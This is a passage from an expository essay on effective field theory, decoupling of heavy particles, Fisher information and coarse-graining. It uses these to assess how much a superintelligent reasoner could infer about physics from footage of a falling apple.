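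The surprising part is that some loop effects are not small at all. Take a heavy particle with the same electric charge as an electron. When a photon turns briefly into this particle and its antiparticle, the electric force changes by an amount that depends on an integral, which Manohar's 2018 lectures work out. For momenta far below M, the integral is approximately

(1/6) ln(M²/μ²) − p²/(30M²)

where μ is the energy at which the physicist has chosen to define the electric charge. The logarithm looks like a failure of decoupling, because it gets bigger as the particle gets heavier. But it doesn't contain p. It rescales the electric force by the same factor in every low-energy process, exactly as a slightly different electric charge would. Only the second part varies with momentum, and it fades as p²/M².

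Suppose that some deeper theory fixes the electric charge at the Planck scale, 10²⁸ eV, and that the heavy particle has a mass of 10¹¹ eV. The logarithm then makes the everyday electric force about 6 per cent weaker than it would be without the particle, while the part that varies with momentum changes the force by only about 1.5 parts in 10²⁶ at a momentum of 1 eV. The 6 per cent shift would be easy to detect if we could compare our world with one that lacked the particle, but we can only measure the electron's charge with the shift already included.

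As *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) states the theorem, positive powers of M never appear in the results, and all the logarithms of M go into the coupling and the normalisation of the fields.

The theorem holds only if the theory that remains after removing the heavy particle is still renormalizable, which means that a finite number of measured constants can absorb all its infinities. *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (2024) adds that no interaction may grow stronger as M increases, and that physicists must define the constants at the energy of the light particles. *Hadronic and radiative decays of the tau lepton* (2013) also excludes theories with spontaneously broken symmetry and theories in which left-handed and right-handed particles feel different forces. The Standard Model has both features. The top quark, for instance, gets its mass from its coupling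 to the Higgs field, so a heavier top would also interact more strongly. This allows exceptions to the theorem, some of which have revealed heavy particles before anyone could produce them.

The condition about definitions is mostly bookkeeping. In the most popular way of defining constants, the top quark still contributes to the running of the strong force at energies where it should have no effect, so physicists have to remove it by hand. *Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026) recommends matching the theories with and without the heavy particle at an energy equal to that particle's mass, which avoids large logarithms.

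Relevant terms are a more serious gap in the theorem. It allows heavy particles to change the masses of light ones but does not limit the change. For a particle like the Higgs boson, the natural size of the change is comparable to the heavy mass. Kaplan notes that keeping such a particle light takes a delicate cancellation. Physicists call the need for this cancellation the hierarchy problem. If such fine-tuning does not occur in nature, a light Higgs is evidence of new particles not far above it in mass. On that assumption, Kaplan suggested in 2005 that the LHC should find new physics above about 10¹² eV. The LHC found the Higgs boson but none of the new particles that this argument had led many physicists to expect. The mismatch is even worse for the energy of empty space, which Kaplan estimates is at least 60 powers of ten below its natural size. The value of a low-energy constant can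 thus hint at heavier physics, but the best-known hint has so far been misleading.

Ball and Thorne used Wilson's method to extend the theorem. For a model with one light and one heavy particle, they showed that a theory of the light particle alone, given enough terms, can match the full theory to any desired accuracy at energies below M. A physicist confined to low energies would therefore never have to accept that the heavy particle exists. A theory with extra coefficients would always fit the data equally well, although a heavy particle might explain the values of those coefficients more simply.

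Symmetries and general principles do not fade in this way. Manohar's 1996 lectures give the example of the rule that two electrons cannot occupy the same state. Non-relativistic quantum mechanics works well without the rule, but a consistent relativistic theory of electrons requires it. The structure of every atom depends on the rule, and no factor of E/M weakens its effect. A low-energy observer can therefore find strong traces of deeper principles in ordinary matter.

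### The top quark in the proton's mass

The proton gives a measured example of how a heavy particle can hide inside a constant. Most of the proton's mass comes from the energy of the strong force that binds its quarks, and only a little from the quarks' own masses. That energy depends on where the running strong coupling becomes large. The top quark is about 180 times heavier than the proton, yet it influences the running, and so the proton's mass varies with the mass of the top:

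m(proton) ∝ m(top)^(2/27)

*Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* derives the exponent by fixing the strong coupling at a very high energy and tracing it to lower energies. Six kinds of quark contribute above the top's mass, where b equals 7, and five contribute just below it, where b equals 7⅔ and the coupling grows faster. If the top were ten times heavier, the faster growth would begin at ten times the energy, and 1/α would be smaller by (⅔ / 2π) ln 10, or about 0.24, at energies below the top's actual mass. The force would therefore become strong at a higher energy, and the proton would weigh more. Only three kinds of quark contribute at the energy where the force becomes strong, so b equals 9 there and the exponent is ⅔ divided by 9, or 2/27.

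Since 10 to the power 2/27 is 1.19, a top quark ten times heavier would raise the proton's mass by about 19 per cent, from 938 million eV to about 1,113 million. One with a tenth of the mass would lower it by 16 per cent. *Hadron Colliders, the Top Quark, and the Higgs Sector* rounds this to 20. An apple gets nearly all its mass from protons and neutrons, so its mass would change by about the same proportion.

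But nobody could have worked out the top's mass by weighing protons or apples. The calculation assumes a particular strong coupling at high energy, which low-energy observers don't know. The running formula above gives a 1/α of about 42 at 10²⁴ eV. Raising 1/α there by 0.24, which makes the coupling about 0.6 per cent weaker, would exactly cancel the effect of a tenfold heavier top. The masses of the bottom and charm quarks affect the proton in the same way as the top's, so changing them could also offset a heavier top.

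This depends on the ideal reasoner not knowing the high-energy coupling. If a theory predicted the coupling, the proton's mass would be evidence about the top quark's mass. The top's mass varies as the proton's mass to the power 13.5, so a 1 per cent uncertainty in the calculated proton mass would become a tolerable uncertainty of about 14 per cent in the top's mass. But the reasoner would first need the right high-energy theory, and the proton's mass alone would be very little help in choosing it.

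Engineers don't have this problem because they start from low-energy measurements. Manohar gives the example of a bridge-builder who needs the density of steel. The density depends on the top quark through the masses of protons and neutrons, but the bridge-builder can find it by weighing a piece of steel of known volume.

### Why the sky is blue

Air scatters blue sunlight more than red. Effective field theory explains this almost entirely through dimensional analysis, without a model of the molecules. As *Effective Field Theory and χpt* points out, visible light has a wavelength of about 500 nanometres while an atom is about 0.1 nanometres across, so the light cannot resolve the atom's internal structure.

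Kaplan's derivation treats each molecule as a neutral point. Because the molecule has no net charge, light can affect it only through the electric and magnetic fields, and the simplest allowed term contains the square of a field. Each field brings in one power of the light's frequency ω, so the amplitude for scattering, whose square gives the probability, contains ω². The term has dimension 7, and its coefficient must therefore be a length cubed. The only length available is the size of the molecule, a. Squaring the amplitude gives the cross-section σ, which is the effective target area that the molecule presents to the light:

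σ ∝ a⁶ω⁴

Six powers of length and four of inverse length give an area, as a cross-section requires. Blue light at 450 nanometres has 1.44 times the frequency of red light at 650 nanometres, so the air scatters it about 4.4 times more strongly. Manohar's factor of 16 is for a doubling of the frequency, which is a larger increase than from red to blue.

Any small neutral object would give the same scattering law. The colour of the sky suggests that the scatterers are much smaller than a wavelength, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what is inside them. The structure of the molecules affects only the overall strength of the scattering, through one or two coefficients. The law starts to fail in the ultraviolet, where a photon has nearly enough energy to excite a molecule.

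The brightness of the sky is more informative than its colour, because it depends on how many molecules there are. If air were a perfectly smooth fluid, light scattered from neighbouring regions would cancel and a clear daytime sky would be dark. Two measurements together are enough to count the molecules. The bending of light by air depends on the number of molecules per cubic metre, N, multiplied by how strongly each responds to the light. The amount of scattering depends on N multiplied by the square of that response. Combining them eliminates the unknown response:

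N = 32π³(n − 1)² / (3βλ⁴)

Here n is the refractive index of air, λ is the wavelength, and β is the fraction of light that clean air scatters per metre. At 550 nanometres, n − 1 is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ and β is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so N is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre. Lord Rayleigh used this relation in 1899 to estimate the number of molecules in air, when some scientists still doubted that atoms existed.

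The sky therefore supports both sides of the dispute over the apple. Light with a wavelength thousands of times larger than a molecule cannot reveal the molecule's structure, but it can show that molecules exist and how many there are. A single molecule's effective area for scattering green light is only 4 × 10⁻³¹ square metres, less than a ten-billionth of its actual cross-sectional area. The scattering is visible because 10²⁵ molecules in every cubic metre contribute to it. Such large numbers can compensate for suppression by the ratio of 0.1 to 500 nanometres, but they help much less with the far larger gap in energy between visible light and a particle of 10¹¹ eV. Rayleigh's method also requires a calibrated measurement of brightness and a separate measurement of refraction, which an ordinary video of the sky does not provide.

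### Light scattering off light

Two torch beams pass through each other with no visible effect. Classical electromagnetism predicts this, because light waves in empty space add together without affecting each other. Quantum theory allows a slight interaction, since two photons can scatter off each other through a loop of electrons.

At energies far below the electron's mass, the electrons disappear from the theory and leave a contact interaction between four photons. The lowest-dimensional terms that the symmetries allow have dimension 8, so the amplitude contains the fourth power of the photon energy divided by the electron's mass. For visible light this factor is

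(2 eV / 511,000 eV)⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

There is a further factor of about α², where α is the strength of the electric force, 1/137. The full formula in Manohar's 2018 lectures gives a cross-section of about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ square metres for two 2 eV photons meeting head-on. This is more than 10³⁷ times smaller than the area of a proton.

Symmetry matters here as much as the electron's mass. If photons could interact through a term of dimension 4, nothing would suppress their scattering at low energy. Manohar shows that gauge symmetry, the principle behind the theory of electromagnetism, rules out such a term. Someone who ignored gauge symmetry would overestimate the cross-section for 2 eV photons by a factor of about 10⁴³.

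All charged particles, including the top quark, contribute loops of this kind. The top quark's mass factor for visible light is (2 / 1.7 × 10¹¹)⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, 22 powers of ten below the electron's. Crossing beams of visible light could not realistically reveal the top quark and would be a very poor way to discover even the electron, whose effects show far more directly in chemistry and electric currents.

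### How the Standard Model became an effective theory

Physicists relied on decoupling long before they had a theory of it. Brauner (2024) notes in *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* that Newton could treat planets as points, and that nineteenth-century scientists learned much about solids, liquids and gases without knowing their molecular structure. By the 1930s physicists were studying nuclear forces in detail, three decades before anyone proposed quarks.

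Effective field theory had to overcome an older view that being renormalizable was a basic requirement for a quantum field theory. In *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, Weinberg (2021) recalls how Feynman, Schwinger, Tomonaga and Dyson learned in the late 1940s to absorb the infinities of electromagnetism into the measured mass and charge of the electron. This method, called renormalization, worked only for theories with a few simple kinds of interaction. Many physicists, including the young Weinberg, accepted the requirement, which seemed to explain why the correct theories were so simple.

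Weinberg came to effective theories through the physics of pions, separately from Wilson's work on the renormalization group, which began in the 1960s. Physicists in that decade had written Lagrangians for pions that gave good results at low energy, but they regarded them as shortcuts and did not trust them for loop calculations. Weinberg later realised that a Lagrangian containing every term allowed by the symmetries could not be wrong, since it would express only those symmetries and the general principles of quantum theory. It would have infinitely many terms, but a calculation to any given accuracy would need only finitely many.

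By the 1990s most particle physicists saw the Standard Model in this way too. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, describes two conclusions drawn from this change. Weinberg and many other physicists still expected an underlying final theory. Others thought there might be an endless tower of effective theories, each largely independent of the one beneath it. Decoupling had also entered a dispute over funding. Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist, had argued in 1972 that discoveries about elementary particles were becoming less and less relevant to the rest of science. He later opposed the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that was estimated in 1987 to cost 4.4 billion dollars. The project ended in 1993.

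Weinberg put the cutoff of the Standard Model, Λ, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ eV, and expected corrections at energy E to be powers of E/Λ. On this view, the Standard Model is simple because more complicated terms are negligible at the energies physicists can reach. This helps the imagined superintelligence, which hopes to guess the laws of physics because they are short. But it also makes the deeper laws harder to find because, as Weinberg argued elsewhere, a wide range of theories would look like a quantum field theory at low energy.

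Weinberg applied the same reasoning to general relativity. Einstein's equations are probably only the leading terms in an infinite series, and the later terms should fade with distance like other irrelevant terms. At one metre, the first quantum corrections would be on the order of the Planck length squared divided by one square metre, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. Someone who somehow inferred general relativity from a falling apple would find no sign of a more fundamental theory in the apple's motion.

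## The case from information theory: how much detail coarse observation loses

An observer can learn from even a tiny effect, depending on how large it is compared with the noise and how many times the observer can measure it. Statisticians combine these two factors into one quantity, which physicists have used to calculate how much observations made only at large scales reveal about a system's fine detail.

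### Telling two predictions apart

Suppose two theories predict values for the same measurement that differ by δ, and the instrument adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the first theory is true, the readings will tend to fall slightly closer to its prediction, and each one will on average favour it a little. The average gain, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is

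δ² / (2σ²)

The unit is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and equals 1.44 bits. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, use the same expression as the distance between two sets of predictions. For any kind of noise, the average gain is called relative entropy.

The gains from independent measurements add up, so the number needed grows as (σ/δ)². In the earlier example, Newton's theory was nine times as probable as Einstein's. To reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Einstein's, the data must favour it by a factor of 891, or 6.8 nats, which takes about 13.6 (σ/δ)² measurements.

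| Size of the effect compared with the noise, δ/σ | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

Three high-definition frames contain 18.7 million colour values. Even if every value were an independent measurement of the same effect, the effect would have to shift each one by nearly a thousandth of the noise to change the odds this much. A year of continuous video at 60 frames per second has 630 million times as many values, but it reduces the required shift by a factor of only 25,000. Assuming independent noise also makes detection look easier than it is, because averaging cannot remove an error that repeats in every frame, such as lens distortion.

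### Fisher information

Physicists often want the value of a constant, with a continuous range of possibilities, instead of a choice between two theories. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how sharply data can determine such a parameter. If p is the probability of an observation and θ is the parameter, then

I(θ) = average of (∂ ln p / ∂θ)²

A small change Δθ in the parameter gives a relative entropy of ½ I Δθ² per measurement. With Gaussian noise, I is the square of the rate at which the prediction changes with θ, divided by σ². After N independent measurements, any estimate that is right on average has a standard error of at least 1/√(NI), which is the Cramér–Rao bound.

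With several parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. The diagonal entries give the information about each parameter when the others are known, and the other entries show how closely the effect of changing one parameter resembles the effect of changing another. The eigenvectors of the matrix are combinations of parameters that the data constrain independently of each other, and each eigenvalue is the amount of information about the corresponding combination.

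In the simple case of the closed room, an observer measures g = GM/R² with a fractional error s. If the parameters are the logarithms of G, M and R, the rows of the Fisher information matrix are (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), all divided by s². Its eigenvalues are 6/s², 0 and 0. The first corresponds to the combination GM/R², and the zeros mean that repeating the measurement gives no information about any other independent combination. If the observer also measures g one metre higher up, the second eigenvalue rises from zero to about 10⁻¹⁵ of the first, because the rate at which gravity weakens with height depends on R. The third stays at exactly zero because G and M appear only as a product.

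The standard error for a combination with eigenvalue λ is 1/√(Nλ). If one eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another, an observer needs 10¹⁰ times more data to measure the weaker combination equally well, as Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) point out in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. The weaker combination is also 10⁵ times less important for predicting the system's behavior, since importance scales as the square root of the eigenvalue. Researchers call combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. The comparison is fair only if the parameters have comparable units, because switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues without changing any prediction, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) note in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*.

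An observer can make as many measurements as there are unknowns and still learn little about some of them. Quinn and colleagues describe a model in which 26 quantities decay at different rates and the observer measures only their sum, at 26 different times, with noise of 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue is about 10⁻⁵⁰, so the experimenter would have to repeat the whole series about 10⁵⁰ times to determine every decay rate. Even at one repetition per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Wide spreads of eigenvalues are also common outside physics. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* reports eigenvalues spanning many powers of ten in all 17 of the biological models it examines.

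### Particles that hop at random

To find out where this hierarchy comes from, Machta and colleagues studied a model that starts without one. Many particles start on one site in a long row. At each time step, a particle either stays put or hops up to three sites to the left or right. Seven parameters set the rates of these seven moves, and all equal 1/7. The parameters do not have to add up to one, so particles can also multiply or disappear. After a chosen number of steps, an observer counts the particles at every site, with the same error each time, and tries to work out the seven parameters.

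After one step this is easy, because the number of particles at each site directly reflects one of the parameters. All seven eigenvalues are equal. After several steps, particles can reach the same site by many routes, so the measurements mix the parameters together. By the seventh step, the eigenvalues span many powers of ten. When the number of steps t is large, they change as follows.

| Combination of parameters | Information about it changes as |
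|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or disappear | t^(3/2) |
| Drift to one side | t^(1/2) |
| Diffusion, or how fast the particles spread | t^(−1/2) |
| Skewness, or lopsidedness | t^(−3/2) |
| Kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are | t^(−5/2) |

The information about each combination shrinks by a factor of about t relative to the one above it. The first three combinations are the constants in the diffusion equation, which describes how ink spreads in water and was in use long before anyone understood molecules. Machta and colleagues conclude that nobody could work out the bond angle of a water molecule from a diffusion measurement, and that predicting diffusion doesn't require it. Transtrum and colleagues illustrate the same loss with two kinds of particle. One hops to random points in a square and the other to random points in a triangle, with the same average drift and spread. The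 two patterns look different after one hop but soon become indistinguishable.

### How many samples the fourth moment needs

Kurtosis is a good test case because the calculation is short. Excess kurtosis compares the tails of a distribution with those of a Gaussian, and it is zero for a Gaussian. When t independent steps add up, its numerator, a fourth-order quantity, grows as t, while its denominator, the square of the variance, grows as t². If a single step has an excess kurtosis of 1, the sum of t steps has an excess kurtosis of 1/t.

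An observer who records the final positions of N particles can estimate the excess kurtosis with a standard error of about √(24/N). To detect a value of 1/t at just one standard error, the observer therefore needs

N ≈ 24t²

In *Information loss under coarse-graining*, Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018) obtain the same figure of 24 from the Fisher matrix, where the information per sample about the fourth-order term is 1/4!, or 1/24.

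| Steps before the observation | Excess kurtosis | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 240,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, so it makes 10¹² random steps in a couple of minutes. The number of samples in the last row is roughly the number of molecules in a cubic metre of air. Even with no other source of error, the observer would have to follow all of them to get a barely significant value for one number, and many different kinds of step would give the same value.

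Raju and colleagues also consider an observer who follows one particle for a fixed time but records its position only once every t steps. This observer has t times fewer data points as well, and the information about kurtosis falls as 1/t³. The information about drift doesn't fall, because the estimate of drift depends only on where the particle starts and finishes.

### A magnet seen from further away

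The hopping model becomes simple because its fluctuations average out. Machta and colleagues then studied a system whose fluctuations do not, the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins like Kadanoff's. At the critical temperature, where the magnet is about to lose its magnetisation, patches of aligned spins occur in every size. The researchers simulated tens of thousands of spin patterns on a 64 by 64 grid with 13 parameters, one for an external magnetic field and 12 for how nearby spins influence each other.

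They first calculated the Fisher matrix for an observer who sees every spin. Next they hid half the sites in a checkerboard pattern, then half of those that remained, and so on, without changing the underlying magnet. When every spin was visible, the eigenvalues for two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the magnetic field, stood out from the rest, which lay fairly close together. As more sites disappeared, the observer lost very little information about temperature and field but more and more about the other combinations. Quinn and colleagues explain that temperature and field control the overall magnetisation and the distance over which spins tend to agree, and an observer can see both in a few widely spaced spins.

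Raju and colleagues derived the rates of loss from the renormalization group. If b is the spacing between visible sites and d is the number of dimensions, the information about an irrelevant parameter falls as

b^−(d − 2λ)

where λ is the exponent at which the parameter's effect grows with scale, and is negative for irrelevant parameters. For a marginal parameter in two dimensions, λ is zero and the information falls as b⁻², simply because there are fewer sites to look at. If λ is −2, it falls as b⁻⁶, so a spacing of eight sites leaves less than a 200,000th of the original information. The information about relevant parameters stays the same, even though their effects grow with scale, because part of a data set cannot contain more information than the whole. The supplement by Machta and colleagues adds a qualification, which is that a weakly relevant parameter, with 2λ less than d, also loses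 information.

This gives a precise meaning to universality, the fact that many different microscopic theories produce the same large-scale behaviour. The Ising model correctly describes the fluctuations in a magnet at its critical temperature, in a liquid about to become indistinguishable from its vapour, and in two liquids on the verge of mixing. The molecules in these systems have very little in common, but the differences are in the irrelevant parameters, and coarse observation loses exactly that information. An observer who recognises the large-scale pattern learns which family of theories the system belongs to, but very little about which theory in that family describes it.

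### Sound in a crystal

In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), the physicists Laughlin and Pines went further, arguing that for some stable states of matter the underlying theory is "unknowable until one raises the energy scale". They introduced the term "protectorate" for such states, whose low-energy behaviour follows only from a general organising principle. A crystal is their simplest example. Any solid with a regular lattice carries sound, whatever its atoms are, because the lattice picks out particular positions and directions in space. In an insulating crystal, sound is the only low-energy motion, so measuring it reveals little about the atoms.

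The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a simple crystal, a chain of identical atoms joined by springs. If the atoms are a distance a apart, a sound wave of wavelength L has a frequency slightly lower than it would have in a perfectly smooth material. The fractional difference is about

(2πa/L)² / 24

For atoms 0.3 nanometres apart and a sound speed of 5 kilometres per second, a 1,000-hertz note has a wavelength of five metres, and the difference is 6 × 10⁻²¹. At 10¹² hertz the wavelength is five nanometres and the difference is 0.6 per cent, which physicists can measure by scattering neutrons from the crystal. "Unknowable" is too strong for audible sound, because the atoms still affect it, although no microphone could detect the effect. But Laughlin and Pines are right about the remedy. The energy needed here is tiny, because a quantum of sound at 10¹² hertz carries only about 0.004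 eV.

Laughlin and Pines suggest that empty space might be a protectorate too. Many features of the Standard Model have counterparts in ordinary materials. For example, the mechanism that gives particles mass closely resembles superconductivity. If the known particles arise from some deeper medium as sound arises in a crystal, the Standard Model would describe low-energy behaviour accurately but reveal very little about the medium. This is an argument from analogy, and Laughlin and Pines accept that nobody knows whether the universe is like this. But it reinforces Weinberg's point that a wide range of deeper theories would look like a quantum field theory at low energy. Laughlin and Pines also point out that bulk matter reveals the exact values of some fundamental constants, so protection does not hide everything.

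Philosophers disagree about what effective theories justify us in believing. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, describes philosophers who think these theories identify the parts of current physics that will survive future discoveries, because those parts do not depend on unknown details. Critics such as Laura Ruetsche reply that this only moves the sceptic's doubts to another level.

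### Information that is tiny but rarely zero

Someone who believes in the ideal reasoner can accept these numbers but point out that most are above zero. Given enough data, a perfect reasoner could measure any combination with a non-zero eigenvalue. Balasubramanian, Heckman and Maloney (2014), in *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories*, support this for fundamental physics. They treat a quantum field theory as a probability distribution over its possible field configurations, and calculate the relative entropy between a theory with an extra term and the same theory without it. For an irrelevant term, the relative entropy shrinks as the scale of observation grows, but stays above zero.

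If the term has dimension six and its coefficient is 1/M², their formula implies that the information falls as (E/M)⁴. At an energy of 1 eV and a mass of 10¹¹ eV, this factor is 10⁻⁴⁴. Observing a larger region may not help much. In a theory that looks the same at every scale, distant measurements are correlated, and Balasubramanian and colleagues find that one snapshot of the field provides essentially one piece of data about the theory, however large the region.

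So the reply is correct, but it places no limit on the amount of data, whereas the apple claim allows only three frames. Some eigenvalues are also exactly zero, as with G and M in the closed room, and in those cases even unlimited data of the same kind would not help.

### Experiments that isolate one parameter

A more practical reply is that the hierarchy depends on the experiment as much as on the system. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that if each experiment measures one parameter at a time, there is no reason to expect a hierarchy. In the hopping model, an observer can avoid it by taking measurements after one step instead of a million.

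Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, tested how much well-chosen experiments can reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Their model of how rat cells respond to two growth factors had 48 parameters, and they simulated all the experiments on a computer. The first experiment left some combinations of parameters uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000. An algorithm then searched 150,475 possible experiments, which varied the doses of the growth factors and raised or lowered the levels of up to three proteins by a factor of 100. It selected the experiment expected to reduce the uncertainty most, added the simulated results to the data, and searched again. After six more experiments, the uncertainty in every combination was below 10 per cent. The algorithm had no access to the true parameter values, and its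 early choices were good even though they relied on poor estimates.

This is strong evidence that intelligence can make up for a good deal of missing data when the reasoner can choose its experiments. But the algorithm already had the right equations and lacked only the numbers in them. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that carefully chosen experiments can make details the model leaves out matter, so that the model fits the data badly. A scientist looking for new physics can learn from the bad fit that something is missing, but not what it is.

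The algorithm also worked by intervening in the cells, whereas a webcam pointed at an apple provides only one fixed experiment. Better experimental design supports the view, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to their book, that a clever mind needs fewer experiments, but it gives much less support to the view that such a mind needs only to watch. For heavy particles, the equivalent of observing the cells after a single step is usually a collision at higher energy.

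### Renormalization as inference in reverse

Some recent work treats renormalization and learning as the same process running in opposite directions. In *Bayesian Renormalization*, Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023) note that a Bayesian reasoner's best model moves towards the truth as data arrive. If the reasoner discards data step by step, the model becomes cruder and moves away from the truth, following equations of the same form as those of the renormalization group. On this view, two theories that differ only above the energy an experiment can reach are equivalent in practice, and a universality class is the set of theories that the obtainable data cannot distinguish. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, using Fisher information to decide which details of a network's parameters can be ignored.

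Despite the symmetry between the two directions, even a very good reasoner can't run renormalization backwards without new data. *Journey from the Wilson exact RG towards the Wegner-Morris Fokker-Planck RG* (2025) explains that any real renormalization procedure must lose information, because otherwise different microscopic theories could never lead to the same large-scale one. If each step removes half the spins in a magnet, for example, the remaining spins don't determine what the removed ones were.

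Mori and Nagasawa (2026), in *Informational and algebraic renormalization group*, extend this to quantum systems, including small ones to which the usual methods do not apply. Each step discards the high-energy part of a quantum state and rescales the rest. They define a measure of how far the state is from one that the procedure leaves unchanged, and prove that this measure never increases. They also cite an earlier result that, for quantum field theories, the same is true of every measure of how well an observer can tell two states apart. Two states that differ only in the discarded part become identical. These theorems hold for any observer, however intelligent, but they give only the direction of the change. The amount lost depends on the system, as it did for the hopping particles and the magnet.

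A reasoner with only coarse data can still list the possible originals and assign each a probability. Where the data carry almost no information, those probabilities come almost entirely from the prior, and a prior that looks neutral may be a poor guide. Quinn and colleagues tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives equal weight to equally distinguishable predictions, on their model with 26 decay rates. The resulting conclusions were 20 standard deviations away from the data.

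## Does a falling object show relativity?

No undiscovered particle hides the effects of relativity, so a video of a falling apple could reveal them if the apple's motion departs from Newton's predictions by enough for the video to record.

### What the footage can measure

Take a webcam that records 30 frames a second and covers a height of two metres with 1,080 rows of pixels. Each row spans about 2 millimetres, so locating the apple to 1 millimetre means getting it right to half a pixel. From one interval between frames to the next, the distance the apple covers grows by

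gΔt² = 9.8 / 30² ≈ 0.011 m

or 1.1 centimetres. The reasoner calculates this as x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, which counts the middle position twice, so the three errors combine to √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 millimetres. That gives g to within about 22 per cent, which isn't enough to tell the Earth from Venus or Neptune. At 60 frames a second the growth is only 2.7 millimetres, and the error is nearly as large as the quantity itself.

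A longer video can reveal smaller effects. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds and fills about 14 frames. Suppose also that careful image processing cuts the error to 0.1 millimetres. The table shows how far several effects shift the apple by the end of the fall, and how many independent measurements would reduce the random error to the size of each shift. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 would take about nine times as many measurements.

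| Effect | Shift over a one-metre fall | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Air drag on a 100-gram apple | 3 × 10⁻³ m | 1 |
| Stronger gravity nearer the ground | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Delay of light on its way to the camera | 10⁻⁹ m | 10¹⁰ |
| Relativistic corrections to the motion | 10⁻¹⁶ m | 10²⁴ |

The effect in the second row is entirely Newtonian. Gravity strengthens slightly as the apple descends, so it falls further by h²/(3R), where h is the height of the fall and R is the Earth's radius. The third row assumes a camera two metres away, level with the middle of the fall. Light from the bottom travels about 6 centimetres further than light from the middle, and the apple moves roughly a nanometre in the extra time. Detecting that movement would show that light has a finite speed, but Ole Rømer had already inferred this from Jupiter's moons in 1676, and it fitted into Newtonian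 physics for two centuries.

The last row comes from (v/c)², which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the end of the fall, and gh/c², which is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The shift is about a tenth of the radius of a proton. At 30 frames a second, 10²⁴ measurements would take 10¹⁵ years.

These counts assume that the reasoner already knows g and exactly how the apple started. If it has to estimate these from the same footage, slightly different values can reproduce most of the shift caused by gravity changing with height. Only about 4 per cent of that shift remains detectable, so the number of measurements needed rises from 4 million to a few billion. General relativity also makes the Earth's pull at the surface about 7 parts in ten billion stronger than Newton's formula gives for the same mass and radius. This difference is millions of times larger than the corrections in the table, but the measured value of g already includes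 it.

### Errors that averaging leaves behind

If each reading has a random error σ and every reading shares a fixed error b, the error after N readings is

√(σ²/N + b²)

With σ at 0.1 millimetres and b at 0.01 millimetres, the two parts of the error are equal after 100 readings, and more footage improves the measurement little. A lens that makes the apple look 0.01 millimetres too high at some point in the picture does so on every drop. If the camera consistently records the last frame a microsecond late, the apple appears 4 micrometres too low, more than 80 times the shift from the change in gravity.

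Air drag is worse, because it imitates the signal. If the drag force is kv² and the apple has mass m, drag holds the apple back by about (k/m)h²/3, while the change in gravity carries it forward by h²/(3R). Both shifts grow as the fourth power of time, so footage of one apple gives only the combination

1/R − k/m

For a 100-gram apple, k/m is about 0.008 per metre, roughly 50,000 times larger than 1/R. A reasoner would have to know the drag to better than one part in 50,000 to detect the change in gravity, however many drops it watched.

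An experimenter can pump out the air. Absolute gravimeters drop a mirror in a vacuum and track it with a laser, and the best measure g to a few parts in a billion. At that precision, the change in gravity with height is obvious, and the analysis has to correct for the light's travel time. A falling object can therefore reveal much more than the apple does, but not effects at the level of 10⁻¹⁶.

### Two apples and a spaceship

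Titotal, replying to Yudkowsky, goes further and argues that the footage counts against Newtonian gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, yet a video of two falling apples shows them moving downwards side by side, with no sign of attraction. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner must imagine an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. It is simpler to suppose that the camera is aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship, or that the ground exerts a constant force on everything.

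Some of titotal's numbers need correcting. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, titotal gets the force about right, at 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, but gives the same figure for the acceleration without dividing by the mass. The acceleration is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, not a tenth of a nanometre, and in empty space they would meet after about 30 hours, not five days. Titotal puts the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital drift at 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The accepted figure is 43, as Wolf, Sanchioni and Read (2023) note in *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*.

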